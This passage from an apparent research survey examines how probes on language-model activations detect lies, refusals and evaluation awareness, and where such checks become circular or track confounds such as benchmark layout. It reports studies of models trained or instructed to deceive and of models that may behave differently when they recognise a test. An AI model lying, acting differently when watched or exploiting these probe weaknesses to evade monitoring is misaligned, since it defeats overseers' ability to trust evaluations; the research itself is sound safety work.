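Generalisation also requires different deceptions to have something in common inside the model. Smith and colleagues give the example of a chess program that often plays discovered attacks, in which moving one piece opens a line of attack for another. These moves could emerge from the program's search through possible positions, with no part of the program representing "discovered attack". An opponent could describe the pattern, but a probe might find nothing that corresponds to it. Smith and colleagues don't think language models work in quite this way, but the example shows that a regular pattern in behaviour needn't have a single internal cause.

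### The case for detecting plain lies

The user with bad knees gets the same bad advice whether the model is scheming, playing a character or repeating a trained reflex. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin et al., 2026) therefore defines a lie without reference to motive. A statement counts as a lie if it contradicts what the model consistently says as a normal assistant with no incentive to lie, even if the statement suits a character the model is playing. This definition settles by stipulation whether a model can lie while role-playing, but it gives evaluators something they can label.

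Three models played 15 characters, including a flat-earther and a medieval physician. Each character's false answers and the normal assistant's true answers were then placed after the same character prompt, so that a probe couldn't use the prompt to tell them apart. On Llama-3.3-70B, eight earlier probes had AUROCs between 0.325 and 0.901. A new probe scored 0.976, and it never fell below 0.900 on any of the three models. Its training data included questions where the prompt told the model to give the wrong answer, which stopped the probe from treating obedience as a sign of truth.

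This is good evidence that a probe can detect when a model's answer conflicts with what it normally says, even when the model is in character. But the test used one-sentence answers to yes-or-no questions, and included only questions the normal assistant answered correctly. A fact-checker could grade such answers without a probe. A probe would be more useful for long replies containing claims that nobody can easily check, but its accuracy on those is still unknown.

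Cooney and colleagues think lie detectors could plausibly become one useful tool among several for auditors looking for problems, even if the detectors pick up something that merely tends to accompany lying. They think current methods are far from producing a detector that could justify confident claims about a model's beliefs, for example that there is less than a 5% chance that the model believes it has the goal of copying itself out of its developer's control.

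This seems right, and for many evaluations the weak hope is enough. Measuring how often a model makes claims it would normally reject doesn't require knowing why it makes them. Even for that purpose, current detectors miss a lot. *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz et al., 2026) compared six detectors at thresholds that flagged 1% of each dataset's honest answers. None caught half of the lies on any of the four models tested.

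### Output graders need the same labels

Grading only the text doesn't avoid the labelling problem, since testing an output grader also requires reference labels. In another MASK scenario, the staff of a church know there are rodents in the building, and a visitor asks the model whether the staff are aware of any. The model says they are, but invents a pest control company and claims the rodents stay well away from the sanctuary. MASK's procedure labels this reply honest, since it checks only whether the reply contradicts the statement that the staff are aware of rodents. An LLM judge that read the whole conversation labelled it deceptive.

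Smith and colleagues found low agreement overall between this judge and MASK's labels, and when they read individual cases, they often sided with the judge. If an evaluator used the judge's verdicts as the reference labels, however, the judge would be 100% accurate by definition, and every disagreement between the judge and a probe would count as the probe's mistake.

Sometimes the text of a reply contains no evidence of whether it is a lie. The benchmark that Al Zami and colleagues used includes questions about hazardous subjects, to which a model may reply "I do not know the answer." The Llama data contains 190 of these replies, all identical, of which 78 were lies and 112 were true. The benchmark's LLM judge couldn't detect these lies, because whether the reply is true depends on what the model knows.

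Activations may help in this case. Al Zami and colleagues took questions that a model could answer and questions that nobody could answer, wrote the same denial after each, and used the difference in average activations between the two sets as a "knowledge direction". This direction distinguished false denials from identical true ones in two models and narrowly in a third, but not in the fourth. Even here, the reference labels assume that each model still had the knowledge when it denied having it, because the benchmark's creators had established what the model knew by asking it in other settings.

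Mistakes in an answer key can also cause a correct answer to be labelled a lie. In a related dataset, a model counts as lying if it picks the wrong answer to a hazardous multiple-choice question that it gets right in harmless settings. When Cooney and colleagues had another model review the key, it disagreed with the key's answer for 34% of the responses labelled as lies and 13% of those labelled honest. The reviewing model will have made mistakes too, but errors on this scale would distort the measured accuracy of both a probe and an output grader.

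Smith and colleagues propose testing both kinds of detector without labelling individual lies. Two equally capable models would play a game that rewards lying well, and only one would have a lie detector. If the detector works, that player should win more than half the time. But in some games, a detector could help without detecting lies. In the party game Werewolf, for example, the werewolves have the most reason to lie, so a detector could succeed just by identifying them. Current models may also struggle to lie well without writing out their reasoning in private, and a player that could read that reasoning might not need a probe.

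## When is an internal state check circular?

A check is circular when an evaluator uses it to confirm something they built into it. With an internal state check, the evaluator can build in the answer through the labels, the prompts that produce the examples, the choice of direction, or an experiment that changes the same number it measures. A circular check may still be useful, but its results aren't evidence for what the evaluator built in.

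### Labels from the grader that the check replaces

Suppose an LLM judge marks 100 warm-up plans as safe or unsafe for bad knees. It wrongly treats duck walks as gentle, so it passes ten plans that it should have failed, and it gets the other 90 right. The evaluator trains two probes on the judge's labels, hoping to replace it with something that uses less compute. One probe copies the judge exactly, including the mistake about duck walks. The other happens to detect knee strain correctly. If the judge also labels a test set with the same mix of plans, the copying probe will score 100% and the accurate probe 90%. The evaluator will then keep the copying probe, even though it is really right on 90% of the plans and the other probe is right on all of them.

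Judges do make systematic mistakes like this. *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors* (2026) had two judges attempt the tasks they were grading. The more expensive judge solved a task about intervals only once in three attempts, and its own answers contained variants of a bug it had praised as a grader. The cheaper judge solved the task all three times and was harder to fool. Three attempts aren't many, but a probe trained on the expensive judge's labels could easily learn to pass the same bug.

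McKenzie and colleagues faced this problem with their high-stakes probes, because GPT-4o labelled both the training data and the test data. They acknowledge that the probes may only replicate GPT-4o's interpretation of "high-stakes". To support the labels, they report that human annotators substantially agreed with GPT-4o, sometimes more than they agreed with one another, and that the labels correlated with some independently identified dangerous behaviours. Both checks compare the labels with evidence obtained independently of them. A higher AUROC against GPT-4o's labels would not have been evidence that the labels were right.

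A probe that imitates an expensive grader can still be worth using. Prasad and colleagues trained probes to imitate a Gemini 2.5 Pro grader and made each reward about 90 times cheaper to compute. To justify the substitution, an evaluator has to show that the probe matches the grader on new responses, though such a match can't show that the grader was right.

The probe may be more accurate than the labels it learned from. If the judge had made its ten mistakes at random, instead of on every plan with duck walks, a simple probe would have had no pattern to learn from them and might have averaged them out. But the evaluator could only find this out by getting labels from somebody else.

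### A direction chosen for its effect

Arditi and colleagues chose their refusal direction partly because adding it made models refuse and removing it made them comply. This is a sensible way to find a direction for controlling a model. *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) notes that researchers who pick a direction by hand often take the candidate with the strongest or most interpretable effect. The reasoning becomes circular if researchers then cite the direction's strong effect on the prompts they used to choose it as evidence that they have found the model's refusal state.

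Part of the problem is the same luck that favours the best of many layers. With 32 layers and five token positions, there are 160 candidate directions. If each had a 1% chance of looking impressive on a small set of prompts by accident, and the candidates were independent, the chance that at least one did so would be

$$1-0.99^{160}\approx 0.80.$$

Directions from neighbouring layers resemble each other, so the real chance would be lower. Still, the chosen candidate's effect will tend to be overestimated, because the researcher chose the candidate for its large measured effect.

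Neuroscientists call this mistake double dipping. Brain scanners measure activity in thousands of small volumes called voxels, and researchers often select the voxels that seem to respond to something before analysing them further. *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience* (Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues, 2009) defines double dipping as using the same data both to make the selection and to do the later analysis. The paper demonstrates the effects of double dipping using brain scans of people who judged either whether a pictured object was animate or whether it was pleasant.

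They first used all the data to select voxels that responded differently between any two conditions. Then they trained a classifier on half of the scanning runs and tested it on the other half. The classifier identified both the kind of object and the kind of judgment with over 90% accuracy. The same procedure gave equivalent results on random numbers, because the selection had already used the test half and so favoured voxels whose noise happened to match across the two halves. When they selected voxels using data independent of the test half, accuracy on the random numbers fell to chance. Accuracy on the kind of judgment also fell to chance, so the original result was apparently an artifact of the selection. Accuracy on the kind of object fell only to about 75%, so that effect was real but had been exaggerated.

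Of 134 brain-imaging papers that five leading journals published in 2008, 57 contained at least one analysis of this type. Kriegeskorte and colleagues didn't think that the main claims of all 57 were wrong, since some distortions would be small and others would affect only side results. Reusing data is harmless when the selection can't bias the result, as when researchers choose a brain region by its anatomy. *The case for formal methodology in scientific reform* also argues against the claim that using data twice always invalidates an inference. An evaluator who reads layer 16 because an earlier study of other prompts did so hasn't used the same data twice.

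The equivalent remedy for a direction is to choose it on one set of prompts and measure its effect on another. This reduces the risk that the effect was luck, but it doesn't show that the direction is useful for grading. Even if steering along a direction causes refusals, ordinary refusals may not come with a high reading, which grading requires. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) covered 50 behaviours and found no meaningful relationship between how far apart positive and negative examples were in the activations and how well steering worked. So evidence that a direction separates examples can't replace evidence that it controls the model, and the reverse is probably also true.

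New data also can't fix bad labels, because the judge will make the same mistake about duck walks if it marks another thousand warm-up plans. *Circular and unified analysis in network neuroscience* makes a related distinction between circular analyses of noise and circular analyses of knowledge, and warns that both can be hard to notice.

### Steering and scoring with the same direction

Suppose that a researcher steers a model by adding $\alpha$ times a direction $r$ to an activation $x$, and then measures success by the projection onto $r$. If $r$ has length 1, then $r\cdot r=1$ and

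$$(x+\alpha r)\cdot r = x\cdot r+\alpha\,(r\cdot r)=x\cdot r+\alpha.$$

Adding $\alpha r$ raises the score by exactly $\alpha$. Take the refusal direction $r=(0.6,\ 0.8,\ 0)$ from the earlier toy example and the activation $(-1,\ 0.5,\ 7)$, whose projection is $-0.2$. Adding $3r$ gives $(0.8,\ 2.9,\ 7)$, whose projection is $0.48+2.32=2.8$. If the threshold is 1, the check now counts this response as a refusal. The calculation doesn't use the model's words, so the verdict would be the same whether the model wrote a good warm-up plan or gibberish. Removing the direction is circular in the same way, because the projection becomes zero even if the model keeps refusing.

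Scoring with a different direction doesn't necessarily avoid circularity. If the researcher steers along $v$ with strength $\alpha$ and scores along $r$, both of length 1, the score rises by $\alpha\,(v\cdot r)$, or $\alpha$ times their cosine similarity. Joad and colleagues' refusal directions for Gemma-2-9B typically have a similarity of 0.5, so steering along one with strength 4 would raise the score along another by 2. A logistic probe trained on the same examples as the steering direction would often have the same problem.

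Reading a later layer makes the result less predictable, though still not independent. The residual stream carries the added vector forward, and the layers in between respond to it. If $\Delta u$ is the resulting change in what those layers add to the stream, the score changes by

$$\alpha+r\cdot\Delta u.$$

Only the second term depends on how the model responds. The researchers who used the refusal metric $R$ read it ten layers after where they steered, so this algebra didn't determine the size of the rise.

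A probe's score can badly misrepresent what an intervention did. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) told Gemma-2-9B to answer incorrectly when asked whether factual statements were true. They ranked the features of a sparse autoencoder by how closely each one aligned with a truth probe's weights, then by how sensitive the model's choice between "True" and "False" was to each one. Only two features were in the top 16 of both rankings.

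They then removed sets of 16 features. One set ranked highly on both lists, and another ranked highly only for the probe.

| Features removed | Relative change in the probe's score | Answers that flipped |
|---|---|---|
| High on both lists | 0.05 | 13% |
| High for the probe only | 0.24 | 6% |

A researcher who judged the interventions by the probe's score would have concluded that the probe-only features mattered most, even though removing them flipped fewer than half as many answers. Removing random sets of features flipped 1% of answers. The gap in behaviour narrowed to 12.2% against 8.5% when Tiwari and colleagues used somewhat larger sets and statements they hadn't used for the rankings. The interventions also didn't restore honesty. In a test on 800 statements, removing features that ranked highly on both lists changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and only four the other way.

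Researchers can safely steer and score with the same direction when they are testing their code. If a researcher adds 3 units along the direction and the projection at that layer rises by 2, the code has a bug.

### Labels that come from the prompt

The labels for most deception probes record only which of two system prompts the model received. Natarajan and colleagues also ignored the last five tokens of each reply, so that a probe couldn't detect whether the statement was going to end truthfully. The instruction is then the only certain difference between the two sets of replies. A probe that identifies the instruction is fine for finding conversations in which somebody has asked the model to deceive. The check becomes circular when an evaluator tests the probe on more examples labeled the same way and reports that it detects deception.

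von Klinski and colleagues show how much this can inflate a result. In the first version of their test, the false answers always followed a character prompt and the true answers always followed the default prompt. One existing probe, trained on honest and dishonest instructions, had an AUROC of 0.862. When they put both kinds of answer after the same character prompt, it fell to 0.438. For the "did you lie?" probe, the AUROC fell from 0.901 to 0.328. A probe trained on true and false replies to the same prompt hardly changed, going from 0.906 to 0.901.

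That last probe did badly on another test, in which the correct answer broke a formatting instruction and the wrong one followed it. For example, the model had to give 7 + 6 in square brackets, and the two answers were "(13)" and "[11]". The probe's AUROC was 0.032, so it nearly always ranked the wrong answer as more truthful. Its training had separated truth from the prompt, but apparently not from compliance with instructions.

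### When one probe has two names

*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) studies the extreme case, in which two labels agree on every training example. The experiments use a simple game in which the system prompt states a secret bit, 0 or 1, and a user who claims to be an ally or a rival asks for it. The model should tell an ally the truth and a rival the opposite.

Jayabahu trained logistic probes to predict the secret bit from the activation at the last token of the prompt. On ally trials, the secret bit is always the same as the answer the game prescribes. Training a probe to predict the bit therefore uses the same activations and labels as training it to predict the prescribed answer, and produces the same weights. No number of ally trials can show which of the two the probe has learned. Jayabahu calls this perfect aliasing.

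On rival trials, the two labels are opposites. Here are four invented rival trials with scores from a probe trained only on allies:

| Trial | Secret bit | Prescribed answer | Probe score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0.2 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 0.6 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| D | 0 | 1 | 0.9 |

To test it as a truth probe, compare each trial whose bit is 1 (A and B) with each trial whose bit is 0 (C and D). Out of the four pairs, only B against C gives the higher score to the trial whose bit is 1, so the AUROC is 0.25. To test it as a probe for the prescribed answer, treat C and D as the positive cases. The pairs are the same, but every win becomes a loss and every loss a win, so the AUROC is 0.75. The same reasoning works for any set of scores if each tie counts as half a win:

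$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{answer}}=1-\text{AUROC}_{\text{truth}}.$$

If a truth probe scores far below chance, the model could have hidden the truth or stopped representing it, but the probe could equally be very good at detecting the prescribed answer.

Jayabahu used rewards to train Gemma-2-9B until it answered falsely on every rival trial in the evaluation. At the final layer, the probe trained on ally trials had an average truth AUROC of 0.006 across three training runs. Jayabahu then tried mixed fitting, training the probe on ally and rival trials together with the secret bit as the label. A probe that follows the prescribed answer would get the rival examples wrong during this training. The mixed probe had an AUROC of 1.000 in all three runs, so the activations still contained the secret bit.

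Two details rule out simpler explanations. The model answered with letters whose meanings changed from trial to trial, so the mixed probe couldn't succeed by detecting which letter came next. It also couldn't succeed by using a weighted sum of the prescribed answer and the speaker's role, because the bit equals the answer for allies and its opposite for rivals.

The comparison between the two probes is flawed because the mixed probe trained on 700 examples and the ally probe on only about 350. Jayabahu didn't run a comparison with equal numbers. The mixed probe's training data also included labelled examples of the rival trials on which it would be tested. So the result shows that a linear probe can recover the bit, but not how much of the improvement came from separating the two labels.

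The system prompt states the bit, so the mixed probe may be detecting a leftover copy of the input. In another version of the game, the model had to work out the bit by comparing the lengths of two queues. In a Gemma model instructed to deceive rivals, the mixed probe stayed at chance through layer 16 and rose to 1.000 in later layers, which makes a simple copy less likely. But no model in this version deceived reliably. The main experiments also used single-letter answers, so the results may not carry over to long replies.

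Recovering the bit also doesn't show that the model uses it. When Jayabahu steered the reward-trained Gemma along the mixed probe's direction, at most two of 1,000 answers became truthful at the strengths tested.

Aliasing doesn't always make a probe follow the prescribed answer. Two other models gave rivals the same answer whatever the bit was, but probes trained on allies still had truth AUROCs of 0.815 and 0.969. Jayabahu doesn't claim that aliasing explains below-chance scores in other studies, but the experiments show that such a score isn't enough to conclude that a model has lost or hidden the truth.

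Probes that learn from honest and dishonest instructions can have a partial version of the same problem. Suppose that half of the rival trials come with each instruction, that the model lies at a rate $d_h$ under the honest instruction, and that it lies at a rate $d_d$ under the deceptive one. The share of trials on which the label "the instruction was deceptive" matches the label "the model lied" is

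$$\gamma=\tfrac12\big[(1-d_h)+d_d\big].$$

In one test, Llama-3.1-8B lied on 11.8% of trials when told to be honest and 68.8% when told to deceive, so the label for the instruction matched the label for what the model did on about 78.5% of trials. Gemma-2-9B followed both instructions every time, so its two sets of labels were identical. The more often a model follows instructions, the harder it is to tell from its behaviour which of the two labels a probe has learned.

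A probe can score well even when the data contains no lies. Jayabahu inserted replies that didn't state a value for the bit, so none could be false. Probes still distinguished the deceptive instruction from the honest one, with AUROCs of 0.989 to 1.000 when test examples shared game episodes with the training data, and 0.66 to 0.95 when both the episodes and the wordings were new.

### Refitting the probe for each condition

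Evaluators often want to compare a model's internal state before and after a change, such as a new system prompt or more training. If they refit the probe each time, a difference in its readings could come from the probe as well as from the model.

Jayabahu tested this with 14 system prompts that told Llama-3.1-8B how to treat rivals in the game, without changing the model's weights. When probes were refitted on each prompt's ally trials, their truth AUROCs on rival trials ranged from 0.080 to 1.000, as if some prompts had reversed the model's representation of truth. A frozen probe, fitted once under another prompt and applied to all 14, ranged only from 0.875 to 1.000. For one prompt, the refitted probe's AUROC was 0.080 and the frozen probe's was 0.986 on the same trials. Both probes were 100% accurate on held-out ally trials, so the usual test would not have revealed the difference.

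Refitting can also hide a change. If an evaluator labels new examples after a model update and trains a new probe on them, a high AUROC shows that the labels can be decoded again. It doesn't show that the original check still works or that the model represents the property the same way as before.

A frozen probe isn't always the better choice, though. When Jayabahu applied mixed probes from the game with a stated bit, unchanged, to the version with the queues, the AUROC on a reward-trained Gemma fell as low as 0.282, while refitted probes reached 1.000. The bit was still decodable, but the frozen probes no longer tracked it. Reporting both numbers shows whether the information has disappeared or the old direction has stopped tracking it.

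### How to break each circle

If a probe was trained on a grader's labels, testing whether the grader was right requires labels from someone else. Those new labels are most informative where the probe and the grader disagree. In the warm-up example, a physiotherapist could choose between the two probes by examining only the ten plans with duck walks, since both probes give the same verdicts on the rest. *Opening LLM Judges* (2026) used 3,349 human labels to fit a probe to the activations of a 24-billion-parameter judge. On 590 other items, the probe matched the human labels 75.3% of the time, compared with 70.0% for the judge's own verdicts.

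A direction chosen for its effect needs a fair comparison as well as fresh prompts, because an arbitrary push might also change the model's behaviour. *SteerCheck* (2026) compares the direction with another built in the same way but with randomised signs. With paired examples, a researcher could flip the signs of a random half of the differences before averaging them, which would remove most of their consistent link to the property. To use the direction for grading, the researcher also has to measure how well it tracks the behaviour in unsteered responses.

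An experiment that steers along a direction should score the outcome without reading the steered activations. A human or a competent LLM judge can score the text. Researchers could also feed the finished reply to the unsteered model and measure the projection there. If they steered at a single layer, the projection at that layer will be exactly $\alpha$ lower than during steering, and any remaining rise comes from the text.

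For labels that come from the prompt, one solution is to put true and false replies after the same prompt, as von Klinski and colleagues did. Another is to test the probe on cases where the model disobeyed, since these are the only ones in which the instruction and the behaviour come apart. This can take a lot of data. If the model obeys a deceptive instruction at a rate $p$ and the evaluator wants at least $n$ disobedient cases, the expected number of trials needed is

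$$N=\frac{n}{1-p}.$$

Getting 25 cases where the model disobeys takes about 500 trials if it obeys 95% of the time and 2,500 if it obeys 99% of the time. If it always obeys, no number of trials is enough.

Fixing aliasing requires training examples in which the competing labels differ, and mixed fitting provides them. In the ally and rival game, these examples are easy to get because the experimenter sets the secret bit and knows when the model is lying. But a developer who hasn't yet caught a model deceiving anyone has no labelled deceptions to add.

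## How can one show that a probe reads the state it is named after?

An evaluator who avoids every kind of circularity can still end up with a probe that reads something correlated with the state it is named after, rather than the state itself. Psychologists have a similar problem, because they can't check an anxiety questionnaire by observing anxiety directly. They call what they want to measure a construct, and a test has construct validity if it measures the intended construct. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) applies this idea to language model benchmarks, and the idea suits probes equally well.

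A measure has convergent validity if it agrees with other measures of the same thing. A refusal probe, for example, should agree with a careful human reader about which replies are refusals. A measure has discriminant validity if it doesn't correlate with measures of different things, so the refusal probe shouldn't give a higher reading just because a request is long. It has predictive validity if it predicts later behaviour, such as whether the model goes on to decline. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) combines the first two requirements: measures of one construct should correlate with one another, and more strongly than with measures of other constructs.

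*Decodability Is Not Validity* (Klein, 2026) shows with a simple example that a high AUROC can't establish discriminant validity. Let $T$ be 1 if a prompt is a test and 0 if it comes from real use. Let $N$ be 1 if the prompt is formatted as a multiple-choice question and 0 otherwise. One probe's score is $s_1=T$ and another's is $s_2=T+0.5N$.

| Prompt | $s_1$ | $s_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Test, multiple choice | 1 | 1.5 |
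| Test, ordinary conversation | 1 | 1.0 |
| Real use, multiple choice | 0 | 0.5 |
| Real use, ordinary conversation | 0 | 0.0 |

Both probes rank every test above every real request, so both have an AUROC of 1.0. But if a user rewrites a request as a multiple-choice question, only the second probe's score rises.

### Recognising a test, or recognising its layout

Validating a probe matters, for example, when the probe is meant to detect evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. A model that behaves well only when it recognizes a test would make safety evaluations misleading. Asking the model is a poor way to find out whether it recognizes a test, because the question itself suggests one, so researchers have tried to detect this from its activations.

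In *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025) asked Llama-3.3-70B questions such as whether it was aware of being evaluated, with "Yes" and "No" as lettered options. They filled in each answer in turn and used the difference between the average activations at the answer tokens as the probe. It separated test prompts from real users' prompts with an AUROC of 0.816, compared with 0.517 for a random direction at the same layer, 0.584 for a classifier that used only prompt length, and 0.598 for one that counted special characters. Nguyen and colleagues concluded that the probe had learned meaningful features of evaluation awareness, not spurious ones.

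Nguyen and colleagues picked the best of 80 layers using the same prompts on which they report the 0.816, but they made no such choice for the random direction. A larger problem is that test prompts tend to look like tests. They noticed that the prompts their probe classified as tests were often more structured. The probe also gave test-like readings for some real users' prompts that resembled benchmark maths problems.

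In *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, Devbunova (2026) tested for this confound by varying context (test or real use) and layout (benchmark or ordinary) separately. The test prompts with a benchmark layout came from standard exams of knowledge, science and maths. The real-use prompts with an ordinary layout were the opening messages of ChatGPT conversations, chosen to match the exam prompts in length. To create real-use prompts with a benchmark layout, Devbunova had a language model rewrite suitable user messages as exam questions. The test prompts with an ordinary layout were the first lines of dialogues from a benchmark of conversational reasoning.

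A logistic probe on Llama-3.1-8B was trained on exam prompts and ordinary user messages, which differ in both context and layout. A second probe was trained on all four combinations of context and layout, so layout no longer predicted the label. The table shows the share of prompts in each group that each probe classified as tests.

| Prompts | Usual training | Training on all four groups |
|---|---|---|
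| Test, benchmark layout | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Test, ordinary layout | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| Real use, ordinary layout | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Real use, benchmark layout | 94.5% | 7.2% |

The probe with the usual training tracked the benchmark layout almost perfectly. Rewriting user messages in a formal academic tone, without that layout, had almost no effect, so the probe wasn't just responding to formal prose. Devbunova concludes that probes trained this way mainly track benchmark structure, though the study tested only linear probes on one model.

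That conclusion is well supported if the labels are right, but they record where each prompt came from, not whether the model took it for a test. A model may well take a real user's question for a test if it comes with four lettered options. If so, the 94.5% includes cases where the probe correctly read the model's mistaken belief. Similarly, the first line of a benchmark dialogue may give no hint of its source, and a probe that reads awareness should then give it a low score despite its label.

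The second probe's success is ambiguous for the same reason. If nothing in those dialogue lines reveals a test, the probe may have got 100% of them right by detecting their source, since it was trained on other lines from the same benchmark. It also classified all 920 prompts from two benchmarks of harmful requests as real use, although all were test prompts. So the study shows that the usual probe can't separate context from layout, but it doesn't establish that the second probe reads evaluation awareness.

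### Why the earlier controls missed the problem

A direction that detects layout would also outperform a random direction. It would outperform prompt length and special characters as well, because neither captures much of the layout. For example, a multiple-choice question can be the same length as a request for a warm-up plan. To rule out layout as the explanation, Nguyen and colleagues would have needed tests without the usual layout and real requests with it. Their main test set had few, if any, of either, since it compared synthetic multiple-choice questions with real users' requests.

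Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, measured how easily text alone separates the two classes in that test set. A classifier that used only word counts had an AUROC of 0.993. Words like "choice" and "choices" pointed to a test, while "write" and "message" pointed to real use. Length alone scored 0.595, close to Nguyen and colleagues' figure, so a poor result for length is weak evidence that other surface features would also do poorly. Comparing the word-count classifier with the probe is unfair, because the classifier was trained on this test set's labels and the probe wasn't. But the classifier's score shows that even a high AUROC on these prompts is weak evidence of evaluation awareness. Word counts also scored 0.993 on the harmful and harmless prompts that Arditi and colleagues used for their refusal direction.

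These results don't prove that Nguyen and colleagues' probe reads layout. Both answers in a training pair followed the same question, so the probe didn't learn from the pairs themselves to associate layout with tests. It may have picked up something that happens to accompany layout, or it may partly read awareness.

### What a random-label control shows

Doubts about what probes measure are older than chat models. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) raised the concern that a probe might learn a task itself instead of revealing what a language model had learned. Hewitt and Liang's probes predicted each word's part of speech from the model's activations. For comparison, they built a control task by giving every word in the vocabulary a random part of speech, which it kept wherever it appeared. A probe can do well on this task only by memorising which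 label goes with which word.

| Probe | Real labels | Random labels | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Small neural network | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

Hewitt and Liang call the difference between real-task and control accuracy selectivity. The two probes are equally accurate on the real task, but the neural network could have got nearly all of its accuracy from memorising. This is one reason to prefer linear probes, although they can memorise a good deal too, since the linear probe scored 71.2% on the random labels. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions whether the control measures only the probe's own ability, because the activations may contain information that helps it recover the random labels.

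Belinkov's *Probing Classifiers* (2021) reviews these and other doubts about probing. One difficulty is that control tasks suit properties of single words, and it is less clear how to apply them to whole sentences. For a property like evaluation awareness, researchers can shuffle the labels among prompts. A probe that scores well on the real labels and near chance on the shuffled ones has found a pattern connected with the real labels, but the pattern could still be layout, because shuffling breaks the label's link to layout as well as its link to awareness. In Noël's data, the word-count classifier passes this control even though it has no access to the model. Its AUROC fell from 0.993 on the real labels to 0.515 on the shuffled ones.

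A more careful shuffle can test for a particular confound. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict whether activations from a model's written reasoning would help it recover the answer when inserted into another run. Earlier activations succeeded more often, so a probe could have scored well by detecting position. One control therefore shuffled the labels only among activations from the same position. Position predicts these shuffled labels as well as the real ones, so a probe that reads only position should do equally well on both. The probes trained on real labels had higher AUROCs than those trained on shuffled labels, by an average of 0.284 in one model and 0.263 in the other.

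For evaluation awareness, the equivalent would be to shuffle the labels separately within each layout. This works only if each layout includes both tests and real requests. If all multiple-choice prompts are tests, shuffling their labels changes nothing.

Random labels also help with directions that come from a difference in means, where memorising is less of a concern. Noël used directions from another study that had contrasted two answers to each of 204 questions. Noël randomly reversed the signs of the differences between answers to produce meaningless directions, searched the same layers as for the originals, and measured how far the best AUROC was from 0.5. Across four models and two prompt formats, this distance was 70% to 116% of the published values. For Qwen2.5-7B, the published distance was 0.190, while the meaningless directions averaged 0.220 with one format and 0.203 with the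 other. When a researcher searches many layers, beating chance is therefore not enough to show that a direction is meaningful. Noël didn't run this control on Nguyen and colleagues' 70-billion-parameter model, whose probe was 0.316 above chance.

### Changing one thing at a time

A more direct test of discriminant validity is to edit the input so that only the suspected confound changes. The size of the effect is easiest to judge against the usual gap between the classes:

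$$\text{sensitivity}=\frac{\text{average change in score after the edit}}{\text{average score of positives}-\text{average score of negatives}}.$$

Suppose tests average 3 on an awareness probe and real requests average 1. If putting real requests into a multiple-choice layout raises their scores by 1.2 on average, the sensitivity is $1.2/2=0.6$, which means the new layout has moved them 60% of the way to the tests' average.

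Klein used this measure on probes for simpler properties, including one for whether a restaurant review was positive about the service. In 90% of the training reviews, the opinion of the food matched the opinion of the service. Klein compared probes whose AUROCs were statistically equivalent to the best. On Qwen2.5-7B, rewriting only what a review said about the food moved these probes' service scores by 54% to 83% of the gap. For probes that distinguished surgeons' biographies from nurses', changing only the person's gender moved the scores by 9% to 42%. To check whether editing alone moved the scores, Klein also replaced neutral words with synonyms, which had little effect.

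The probes relied on the wrong property mainly because of their training data. In ordinary product reviews, first-person writing is almost unrelated to whether the review is negative. When Klein chose training examples in which the two were correlated, the probes became sensitive to first-person wording. Training without the correlation removed most of the systematic effect, but some restaurant probes kept a sensitivity of up to 0.28. An evaluator building an awareness probe should therefore balance layouts in the training data rather than rely on the probe to ignore them.

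If the data can't be balanced, choosing better among existing probes can still help. Klein picked the probe that best ranked cases where the target and the confound disagreed, rather than the one with the highest AUROC. This lowered the average sensitivity of the restaurant probes on Qwen from 0.69 to 0.54, while AUROC fell by only 0.012. Performance on these cases shouldn't be the only criterion, since a probe that reads only the confound, with its sign reversed, would rank them perfectly.

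These tests cover only the confounds somebody has thought of. A probe unaffected by layout might still respond to the topic, or to how realistic the names in a prompt sound. The edits can also change more than intended. Two language models judged that 12% to 22% of Klein's accepted edits for adding or removing negation had also changed the opinion, its strength or a fact, or had damaged the text.

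### Agreement with other measures

One test of convergent validity is to build the same probe in different ways and compare the results. Noël wrote six ways to present a prompt as an evaluation and six ways to present it as real use, then paired them to make 36 contrasts around identical tasks. Directions from different contrasts had an average cosine similarity of only 0.37, although all were supposed to represent evaluation awareness. Directions from the same contrast but different tasks had a similarity of 0.9995. Adding more tasks would therefore estimate the effect of one choice of wording more precisely without giving a better measure of awareness.

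The choice of wording also affected comparisons between models. With some contrasts, the larger of the four Qwen2.5 models in the main experiment seemed more aware of being tested, and with others they seemed less aware. Noël found both trends in two other model families. Differences between the Qwen2.5 models accounted for just 0.8% of the variance in the scores, though four models are too few to estimate that figure precisely.

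A probe's readings can also be compared with scores of the model's replies. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, built probe directions from 16 pairs of prompts. Each pair presented the same task once as coming from a real user and once as coming from an evaluator. At the best layer, these directions separated test prompts from real ones with an AUROC above 0.7 in each of six models. The researchers then gave the models 1,000 prompts from the honesty benchmark MASK, and an LLM judge scored from 0 to 3 how clearly each reply showed awareness of a test. The correlation between the probe's reading and the judge's score did not exceed 0.19 in any model or layer. In four of the six models, random directions reached higher correlations than the probe.

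This lack of agreement is not very informative. Every prompt came from a test, so the models' awareness of being tested may not have varied much. The judge also gave at least 93.9% of each model's replies a score of 0, which left little variation for the probe to predict. And a model can recognize a test without mentioning it. A better comparison would include real users' prompts and more replies that discuss being tested.

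The result is also weak evidence of predictive validity, because remarks about a test are not the behaviour that worries evaluators. To check predictive validity, researchers could give a model the same tasks as obvious tests and as realistic requests, then measure where its behaviour changes. A good awareness probe should predict which tasks show a change better than a classifier that reads only the prompt.

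### Information that the model uses

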